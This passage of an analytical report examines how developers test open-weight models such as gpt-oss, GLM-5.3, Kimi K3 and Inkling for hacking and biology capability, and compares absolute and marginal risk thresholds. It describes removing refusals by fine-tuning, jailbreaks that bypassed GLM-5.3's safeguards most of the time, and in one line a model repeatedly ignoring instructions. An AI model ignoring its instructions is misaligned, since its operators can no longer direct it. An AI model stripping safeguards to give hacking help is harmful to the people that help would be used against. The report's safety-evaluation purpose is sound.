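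The review also had limits. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which ruled out long laboratory studies. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the final paper and an earlier draft, though it says its conclusions did not change. The review is good evidence that the experiments improved, but METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

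### A firm that retrains the model and republishes it

METR also describes a case that OpenAI's assumptions left out. A biology start-up with more resources than the assumed attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research, then publish the new weights for others to build on.

Suppose the start-up spends $20 million teaching the model to plan experiments and interpret failed ones. It has no harmful purpose, and its scientists leave the refusals in place. A small group that could never have paid for this biology training then downloads the new model and removes the refusals for a few hundred dollars. The group now has a model that the attacker in OpenAI's test could not have made with a seven-figure budget.

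OpenAI could not easily have tested for this, because each increase in the assumed budget makes the test more expensive and there is no obvious place to stop. But it could have published an estimate of how scores rose with spending. If the biology scores had levelled off well before the end of training, a larger budget for the same method would be less worrying. If they were still rising, the conclusion should apply only to budgets up to what OpenAI spent.

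The start-up is better placed to test its own model, since it knows what data it used and how much the scores improved. It can't rely on OpenAI's result for gpt-oss. It would need to remove its model's refusals, give it some further training and test that version, as OpenAI did.

### After the release

The cyber result dates from just before the best models improved rapidly. TechInformed reports that scores on one set of hacking challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within a few months. By December 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models were likely to reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model's success rate on individual tasks averaged 100%, both in network attack simulation and in finding and exploiting software flaws.

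The weights of gpt-oss have not changed, but attackers now have better ways to improve it. Wallace and colleagues trained it on successful hacking attempts by an early version of o3. Someone repeating the experiment today could collect examples from a far stronger model, or use one to write a better scaffold. This might still achieve little, because gpt-oss may be too small to learn the general skills it lacked. OpenAI could find out by repeating the fine-tuning with current methods, and could then correct its published estimate.

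## Models hosted or staged first and opened later

In 2026, several developers offered a model through a hosted service and released its weights a week or two later, whereas OpenAI had published gpt-oss without hosting it first. A developer can use the time between hosting and release to retrain the model as an attacker would and measure the result. It can also add safeguards or give security teams time to prepare. Those steps may reduce harm, but they don't show what people could do with the weights.

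### GLM-5.3: two weeks of extra assessment

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Subscribers to its coding service could use the model that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), but the company held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the company's explanation that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Z.AI needed two weeks to test it and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

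The company had planned only part of this improvement. It rewarded the model during training for finding flaws, but did not expect it to get so much better at turning them into working attacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares the new model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
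|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find a known flaw and trigger an error to confirm it | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible towards a full attack, given a flaw | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym | Complete as many of 869 attack-development tasks as possible in 2 or 6 hours | 29 or 39 | 105 or 130 | 216 or 293 |

According to the card, GLM-5.3 had one attempt at each CyberGym and ExploitGym task, at its highest reasoning effort and without web tools. The card doesn't say whether refusals or filters affected the scores. GLM-5.3 completed 25 more ExploitGym tasks in six hours than in two, so the time limits may also have lowered its scores, and someone running a downloaded copy can let it work for longer.

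These are the same scores that Z.AI announced on 14 August, so they don't measure the effect of the two extra weeks. If the company trained the model to refuse more requests then, the published weights would also differ from the version it had tested. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the new information released with the weights was the licence and the notes on how Z.AI had run the benchmarks.

Z.AI announced the release of the weights on 28 August, although noze dates their appearance to 25 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that the company said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment. The model card has no safety section and does not mention adversarial fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.AI, write that vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access followed, and the weights came out after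 "safety evaluations and release preparations were complete". Their account does not mention adversarial fine-tuning either, although in the same framework they call such tests a necessary step before an open release.

The framework came out in November, so Z.AI did not break a rule it had already published. But nobody can tell from the card or the framework's account whether the company met the standard its staff later helped write. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) likewise concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

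Two weeks would have been long enough for at least a basic test. Researchers at FAR.AI used 51 training examples to remove refusals from models with up to 405 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 is larger, at 753 billion, but Z.AI had just trained it and had the equipment to do this. The company could have run the same three benchmarks on a refusal-free version and published both sets of scores.

### Which protections survive the download

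Z.AI told Reuters that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to restrict the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. Of these protections, only the refusal training is part of the weights. Z.AI acknowledged before the release that it could not control how people would modify or use the model.

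The model's refusals were weak even without retraining. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they have a stake in that comparison. It also reflects differences between the products more than differences in the two companies' refusal training, since Anthropic can add filters to a hosted Claude, while anyone running a downloaded model can leave them out. For someone deciding whether to publish weights, the bypass rate matters more than the comparison, because if simple techniques work most of the time, an attacker may not need to fine-tune the model at all.

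Z.AI's licence also requires a Z.AI security review for companies that let others run or fine-tune the model as a service and that, together with their affiliates, have more than $10 billion in annual revenue. They must pass the review before any commercial use, and Z.AI decides what it covers. The clause could lead a large cloud company to add filters for its own customers, but it does not apply to smaller hosts, and a criminal with a private copy would ignore it.

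Hardware is a more practical obstacle. Cornelißen calculates that the full model takes up about 1.5 terabytes and the most heavily compressed version, which is markedly lower in quality, 217 gigabytes. A computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a moderately compressed version. He argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford such a machine could already have paid about $20 for hosted access. That is a fair point about cost but, as he also notes, a provider cannot lock out someone running their own copy. For an attack that takes many attempts, this may be worth far more than the price of the hardware.

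### Tests published after the release

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

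Japan's AI Safety Institute followed with an evaluation on 30 October, nine weeks after the release. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This finding agrees with the jump Z.AI had reported on ExploitBench.

These results came too late to affect this model's release, but they help defenders decide how urgently to fix their systems and can inform the decision about Z.AI's next model.

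The delay may still have helped defenders in another way. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws in 269 software projects, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Giving maintainers the model before attackers have it resembles how security researchers tell a software company about a flaw before telling the public. But two weeks is a short time to fix hundreds of serious flaws. Anthropic had announced the comparable Claude Mythos Preview about five months before Fasano and colleagues wrote, and had given it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

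### How far further training took GLM-5.2

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.AI attributes every gain to later training. The pair is useful evidence about the access gap because outsiders could download GLM-5.2 from 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February. Within two months of GLM-5.2's release, Z.AI had raised the ExploitBench score by 30 percentage points.

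An accurate test of GLM-5.2 in June could therefore still have greatly understated the gains from more training. The 8-point margin in the worked safety case would have covered only about a quarter of the increase. Under many of the current rules, a larger model or a new architecture might have prompted a new assessment, but the model's size and architecture stayed the same.

Few attackers could repeat what Z.AI did. The company used AI agents to build large numbers of practice environments, had other agents check that each task was solvable, and ran long training exercises on a very large model. It may also have started from an internal version of the base model that outsiders didn't have. The 30 points are best read as what an expert developer can add, which is much more than a criminal group with a few rented chips could. But a legitimate company could do similar work and publish the result,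 as METR feared might happen with gpt-oss, and anyone could then download it.

The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash shows how a staged release can draw attention away from the model most people use. Z.AI first offered it anonymously on platforms such as OpenRouter, under the name Ox Alpha, and published the weights on 27 August. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the larger GLM-5.3 94,403 times, according to noze. Z.AI's statement about two extra weeks of assessment was about GLM-5.3. Flash has fewer than half as many parameters, so it may be less dangerous, but far more people can run it. Applying either model's test results to the other would require separate evidence.

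### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of the model's cyber capabilities, UK AISI / CAISI (2026). Moonshot therefore had access to outside evidence four days before the deadline, when it could still have postponed the release.

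The institutes ran two tests:

- On ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.
- In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading US models reached step 28.5 on average.

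Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so refusals probably do not explain the low scores. The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards for the US models. The results are therefore reasonable evidence of what Kimi K3 could do for someone who downloaded it and did not modify the weights. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because they had to work around Moonshot's hosting arrangements, and they describe the results as preliminary.

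The results are weaker evidence of what people could do with the model after retraining it. The published assessment describes no fine-tuning, and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark, then more than doubled its score after Z.AI trained it further. Repeated attempts also make success more likely. If each independent attempt has a one in ten chance of completing the simulated attack, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance that at least one will, although the one in ten rate rests on a single success. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attacker would find it much harder to make 22 attempts on a real network without being caught.

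*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* interprets Kimi K3's failure on all 41 tasks as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. That was a sensible interpretation for Kimi K3 in July, but it does not apply to GLM-5.3, which scored 22 points higher on the benchmark. Together, the two models' scores suggest that such reassurance may last only a few weeks.

Moonshot began offering its next major release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026, after removing cyberattack material from its training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. The weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

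The removal took away 9.5 points of a gain that would otherwise have been 57.5, or about a sixth. An attacker who downloads the model therefore has most of the ability without modifying it. The two scores don't show how much training would restore the other 9.5 points, and filtering has proved durable in some experiments and easy to undo in others. But even if nobody could restore them, the model would still score 48 points more than its predecessor, so a below-threshold result for the older model would be very weak evidence about this one.

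Hacking also depends on general skill at programming and long tasks, which Moonshot would not want to remove from a model it sells for those purposes.

### Inkling and Inkling-Small

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives a single release date and lists both hosted access and downloadable weights, so the public appears to have had no hosted-only period. The staging took place before the launch, when outside testers received access.

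Thinking Machines describes three groups of internal tests. The first assessed what the model knew about weapons and hacking and whether it could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the model as an agent with tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Testing all three formats makes sense because the model accepts them all, and a model trained to refuse a written request may not refuse the same request in a recording.

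Four outside organisations also tested the model, but only one of them looked at weapons and hacking:

| Tester | Subject |
|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cybersecurity |
| Scale AI | Requests that break the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

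"Four independent testers" is therefore accurate, but it could mislead someone checking a capability threshold for biology or hacking, who has only one outside test to rely on. Thinking Machines says the testers found no capabilities that would add meaningfully to real-world risk beyond existing open models or, where relevant, no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models'. The second is a separate finding about refusals, which may not last after the release.

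The model card adds little about the company's fine-tuning study, which found that training the model to comply gave no extra help with weapons or hacking. It mentions "refusal-suppressed variants" but, like the company's post, gives no scores for them and no details of the training. Its only safety figures are for the model as released, which scored 78.0% on adversarial prompts from FORTRESS and 98.6% on StrongREJECT, another test of how well a model resists harmful requests. Both scores measure protection that a downloader can remove.

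Without scores, nobody can tell how close the altered versions came to any threshold, or whether next year's better tools might push them past it. Wallace and colleagues published such results for gpt-oss, so it is evidently possible to disclose them.

Two weeks later, Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters to Inkling's 975 billion. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports the same types of test, including refusal-suppressed variants, and reaches the same conclusion. Testing the smaller model separately was worthwhile because it outperformed Inkling on some benchmarks. It scored 89.5% to Inkling's 87.2% on difficult science questions, and 80.2% to 77.6% on a set of software repairs. It did much worse at recalling facts, scoring 20.6% on a test where Inkling scored 43.9%.

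A company that relied on the larger model's result might have misjudged dangers that depend on reasoning or programming, though not those that depend on recall. More people could also modify and use Inkling-Small, because a compressed version fits on one high-end B300 chip, while Inkling needs at least four.

### The cases compared

| Model | Hosted from | Weights public | Evidence available by then | Evidence about retrained weights |
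|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Due by 27 July | UK AISI / CAISI's cyber tests of the hosted model | None in the joint assessment |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | Z.AI's benchmark scores, and a statement that it had done two more weeks of assessment | None on the model card |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | A hacking score with and without cyberattack material in training | The two scores do not measure it |
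| Inkling | 15 July | 15 July | Internal tests, four outside testers and a fine-tuning study | No new uplift after training to comply, but no scores |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 30 July | Internal and outside tests and a fine-tuning study | The same finding, again without scores |

Moonshot and Z.AI each opened a model 11 to 14 days after first hosting it. That was enough time for a short government assessment of Kimi K3, but not for CAISI's fuller assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out 34 days after the hosted launch. If Z.AI had waited five weeks instead of two, it could have read that assessment before deciding whether to open the model. It would have lost some commercial advantage by waiting the extra three weeks, though customers could have kept using the hosted model.

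Little observed misuse during a hosted period is also poor evidence that a model is safe to open. Thinking Machines suggests using monitored public access to see what kinds of misuse appear before removing the controls. This can reveal careless misuse and common jailbreaks. But if a developer has announced that it will release the weights in two weeks, a patient attacker has good reason to wait for an unmonitored copy, so the developer's logs may not include the people it most needs to learn about.

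Thinking Machines also proposes hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate stage, and this would be more informative. With customers' permission, a developer could run its dangerous-capability tests on the models they have fine-tuned and see how much dangerous capability outsiders add, including with data its own testers would not have thought to use. The developer would still have to do the deliberately harmful training itself, since few customers will attempt that under supervision.

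In these cases, developers published the most detail about refusals and the abilities that attract customers. GLM-5.3's model card lists the software version, sampling settings and time limits for more than a dozen benchmarks, three of which measure hacking ability. To judge an open release, readers also need results for a version with its refusals removed and a version trained further on hacking tasks. Z.AI could add these as two more columns. It has already built the tests, so most of the added cost would be in the training.

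## Judging the new result against a fixed threshold or against existing models

Once a developer has retrained its model as an attacker would, it has to decide whether the resulting score is low enough to publish the weights. It can compare the score with a fixed capability threshold (the absolute test) or with the scores of models that people can already download (the marginal test). A model passes if:

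absolute: score + margin < threshold

marginal: score − best score of an existing open model ≤ allowance

The allowance is the increase that the developer considers too small to matter.

The two tests can give different results. In the worked safety case, the model scored 47% after biology training, or 55% with the margin, so it fails a 50% threshold. But if someone has already published a model that scores 46% after the same training, the release adds only one point and passes the marginal test. A model that scores 35% passes the absolute test, but if the best open model scores 10%, publishing the new one would give attackers a much more capable model. A developer that looked only at the threshold would miss this.

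### The marginal argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the marginal argument its first careful form. They wanted to know how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. An open model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens sounds alarming, but it adds little if the same information is on Wikipedia. Their analysis has six steps:

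1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six had not established an added risk, though the threats they described could still be real. The researchers then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers and defenders had used similar tools for years, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop.

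The first of these judgements was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two and a half years later, people could download GLM-5.3, which completed more than 100 attack-development tasks in Z.AI's own tests. A finding of low marginal risk therefore needs an expiry date, as a below-threshold result does.

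The analysis also works with other baselines, including a more restricted release of the same model. That baseline suits a company that already hosts its model, because attackers can already try to misuse the hosted version. The added risk from publishing the weights is the misuse that filters, bans and the lack of training access currently prevent. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted safeguards work well, so the company would have to measure their effectiveness too.

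They also say that their framework is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It does not compare the benefits of openness with the added risk, and it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of.

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged in marginal terms. The more guarded *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls marginal risk "one approach" and says it is complex in practice because a release's effects depend on context and are hard to estimate. It adds that small increases in risk that each look acceptable can compound into a large one. It recommends that developers of open models use the tests that exist for closed models and also allow for people who fine-tune the model and remove its protections, so a comparison with other models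 doesn't replace that work.

### How developers use it

OpenAI considered marginal risk more heavily for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do little about misuse once the weights were public. Wallace and colleagues compared their maliciously fine-tuned version with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, on OpenAI's biology tests. The fine-tuned version was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and clearly better than all three on TroubleshootingBench. On Gryphon Free Response, the scores were too close to rank it against any of them. On SecureBio's tests, it beat DeepSeek with browsing by about 3 to 5 points, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but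 would not significantly advance the frontier.

Thinking Machines relied mainly on the same kind of comparison for Inkling because the model was not among the most capable. But the company says a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its suitability for customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use, but it published no measurements of these effects. It expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

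Developers can also use the marginal argument to justify weaker safeguards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls marginal risk a generally sensible approach, but notes that some companies may now lower their protections if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. According to Google DeepMind's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, if similarly capable public models have few mitigations, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low".

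OpenAI's version is in Section 4.3 of its *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements after rigorously confirming the facts. It sets three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
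- OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The section lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards but does not move the threshold, so a model rated High keeps that rating. It is hard to apply to an open release. If a rival has published weights with refusals that anyone can train away, OpenAI could not publish similar weights and still be much more protective than the rival, unless it had removed dangerous knowledge in a way that lasted. The section is better suited to loosening the filters on a hosted model.

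Section 4.2 also allows OpenAI to use the marginal argument. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the section doesn't repeat the three conditions. A competitor's weak protections could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI announcing an adjustment, although the company does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

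### Comparing like with like

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open models. As a partial check on what an attacker could add to those models, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that reportedly combines DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

Suppose an existing open model and a new one both score 40% as released. After the same biology training, the old model scores 42% and the new one 55%, so the release raises the best score available from an open model by 13 points. A developer that retrained only its own model, as OpenAI did, would measure a 15-point increase and slightly overstate the marginal risk. A developer that compared the two models as released would measure no difference.

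OpenAI's error was therefore on the cautious side for the decision about gpt-oss. But it did not establish how dangerous the existing models already were, which later developers need to know for their own comparisons. Few other developers have provided this information. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation practices they propose for open weights, and most met none.

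Equal scores can also hide a difference in cost. Suppose two models each succeed in 3% of attempts at a hacking task, and each attempt takes an hour. The older model needs eight chips and the newer one needs a single chip, at $4 per chip per hour. With $320, an attacker can make 10 attempts with the older model and 80 with the newer one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

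1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26% with the older model

1 − 0.97^80 ≈ 91% with the newer model

The marginal test would show no increase, because the models have the same success rate per attempt. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at scores, and models may also differ in how often they make things up and how easy they are to run or fine-tune. A developer can include cost by giving each model the same dollar budget instead of the same number of attempts.

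### Ten small steps

Suppose the best open model scores 25% after adversarial fine-tuning, and the threshold is 50%. Developers then publish ten models, one after another, each scoring three percentage points higher than the last. Every developer applies the marginal test with an allowance of five points.

| Release | Score after fine-tuning | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original 25% | Score with an 8-point margin |
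|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 3 | 3 | 36% |
| 5 | 40% | 3 | 15 | 48% |
| 6 | 43% | 3 | 18 | 51% |
| 9 | 52% | 3 | 27 | 60% |
| 10 | 55% | 3 | 30 | 63% |

All ten pass the marginal test. Under the absolute test, the sixth developer would have had to stop, because its score plus the margin is above 50%. By the ninth release, an open model exceeds the threshold even without the margin, although no developer added more than three points.

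The developers might not detect these steps. On a test with 150 questions, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 4 points. If the errors in two such scores are independent, the 95% confidence interval for their difference extends about 11 points either way. All ten developers could then truthfully report no statistically significant increase over the previous model. For the interval around a three-point difference to exclude zero, they would need more than 2,000 questions, or a comparison of the two models' answers question by question.

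*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects basing open release decisions on comparisons with earlier open releases, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical capability without any clear jump, and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

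The drift comes from updating the baseline after every release. OpenAI's High threshold for biology also relies on a comparison, but its baseline is the tools available in 2021, so it does not change when someone publishes a new model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently say which they use. A statement that a model adds "little marginal risk" is hard to interpret without the date of the baseline.

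Companies might also include models they expect competitors to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally prefers marginal thresholds where AI worsens an existing danger, but points out that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. It also recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

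*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dismisses the idea of marginal risk as an excuse. It compares AI developers to a laboratory that works on dangerous pathogens with poor security. One argument in the discussion of the post is that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so the marginal risk from each should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A response disputes this with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%. Without one of them, it would be 1 − 0.2^2, or 96%, so each developer could say that it adds only 3.2 points. The numbers are extreme, but they show why adding up the marginal risks that developers report doesn't give the total.

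### What refusing to publish would achieve

Defenders of the marginal test reply that withholding a model achieves little if attackers can download an equally good one. Suppose an eleventh developer in the example has a model that scores 52%. It fails the absolute test, but someone has already published a model that scores 55%. If the two cost the same to run and respond similarly to further training, refusing to publish the weaker one protects hardly anyone.

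This is a good argument for publishing something that attackers already have, but it is weak if the new release is even slightly better. The ninth developer in the example could not have made this argument, because the best open model then scored 49%. That developer's release also raised the baseline for the tenth.

Publishing also has benefits that neither test measures. Open weights allow privacy and outside scrutiny, and Bengio and colleagues note that people with few resources can adapt open models to neglected languages or specialised work. They say these benefits may outweigh the added risk if a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will accept. Defenders can also use open models to find and repair weaknesses, so a model with the same score may become less dangerous over time. Thinking Machines says that a model held back today could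 become safe enough to publish later as society's defences improve.

The developer should judge the benefits by the same marginal standard as the risks, though. If an equally capable model is already free, hospitals and researchers can use it too, so they gain less from a second one. A new model may still be worth publishing because it is cheaper to run or works in more languages, but lower running costs also help attackers.

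The two tests work best together. A developer could use the absolute test as its normal rule and allow an exception only when an equally capable and equally cheap open model exists. It would have to fine-tune both models in the same way and announce that it was using the exception, as OpenAI's Section 4.3 requires for weaker safeguards. The exception would let developers match what is already public but not exceed it, which would prevent the steady climb in the example. Capability tests would have to be large enough to show whether the new model matches the open one or exceeds it.

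### A lower threshold for open weights

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI goes further and recommends a lower capability threshold for open models than for hosted ones. Tse and colleagues give three main reasons:

- More kinds of people can misuse the model. A single release reaches ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups, and the developer cannot admit some and exclude others.
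- The developer cannot monitor how people use the model or stop those who misuse it.
- Nobody can recall the weights.

Tse and colleagues combine these considerations with the model's capability and society's ability to withstand the harm. For example, if DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, society may be able to tolerate a more capable biology model. They recommend an overall judgement but don't say how many points lower the threshold should be.

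The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others remove the safeguards or fine-tune the model for harm | Publishes the weights, with documentation and basic safety practices |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protections | Restricts or stages access, for example by hosting the model or admitting only vetted researchers |
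| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line for a particular danger | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

The yellow zone lets a developer host a model instead of publishing its weights or withholding it completely. This is useful because many of the protections that make a hosted model tolerable disappear with an open release. If people discover after publication that a green model belongs in the red zone, the developer cannot recall the weights, and hosting platforms and defenders have to limit the damage.

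Tse and colleagues also scale testing to a model's marginal risk, but use the most capable closed models as the baseline. Models that exceed this baseline need the most intensive evaluation and outside audits, while models well below it need only simpler checks. This could let a dangerous model through with little testing, because an attacker cannot use a safeguarded closed model as freely as downloaded weights. An open model could be far behind the best closed models and still be the most dangerous one anyone can download. As closed models improve, the same open model would qualify for lighter testing without becoming any safer. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by asking developers to review regularly whether cumulative progress calls for a different threshold.

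### Counting the loss of safeguards twice

Lowering the threshold for an open model because its safeguards will disappear may penalise the model twice for the same loss. If the testers removed the refusals, turned off the filters and trained the model on dangerous material, the score already reflects what people can do without those safeguards.

This objection may apply to Tse and colleagues' proposal. They say that developers should assess open models by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from them, but they apply the lower threshold to a model's "as-released" capability. If "as-released" capability means the score with refusals intact, the lower threshold is a poor way to make up for what the test missed. In the earlier example of two models that both scored 3%, one would have scored 60% without its refusals and the other would still have scored 3%. No threshold on the original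 score could separate them, so the developer has to remove the refusals and test again.

If "as-released" means the score after adversarial fine-tuning, the objection is much stronger, though it doesn't apply equally to every consequence of publishing the weights:

| Consequence of publishing the weights | Where to count it |
|---|---|
| Refusals and filters no longer protect the model | In the score, by testing without them |
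| People can train the model further | In the score, by training it at least as hard as the assumed attacker could |
| Skilled people can share modified versions | In the choice of attacker, by assuming that novices can get an expert's version |
| Nobody can monitor users or ban them | In the threshold, unless it already assumes no safeguards |
| Nobody can recall the model when better methods appear | In a larger margin or a lower threshold, but not both |

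Whether the lack of monitoring justifies a lower threshold depends on how the developer defined the original one. OpenAI requires its strong safeguards against misuse only for models that reach its High threshold, so models below it are not supposed to need them. It also tells testers to fine-tune a model if its weights are expected to be released. Under these rules, the same threshold can apply to hosted and open models, because the score already reflects the difference in access. A company that set its threshold assuming it could monitor for misuse and ban attackers would need a lower one for open weights.

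Open weights can't be recalled, which is a separate problem because even a thorough test covers only the methods available at the time. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the company allows a margin of 8 points for a hosted model, so the score must be below 42%. For an open release, it widens the margin to 15 points to allow for future methods, which lowers the limit to 35%. It could get the same limit by keeping the 8-point margin and lowering the threshold to 43%. If it did both, it would count future progress twice and the limit would fall to 28%. It would then reject a model that scored 30%, even though its own estimate of future progress put that model safely below the original 50% threshold.
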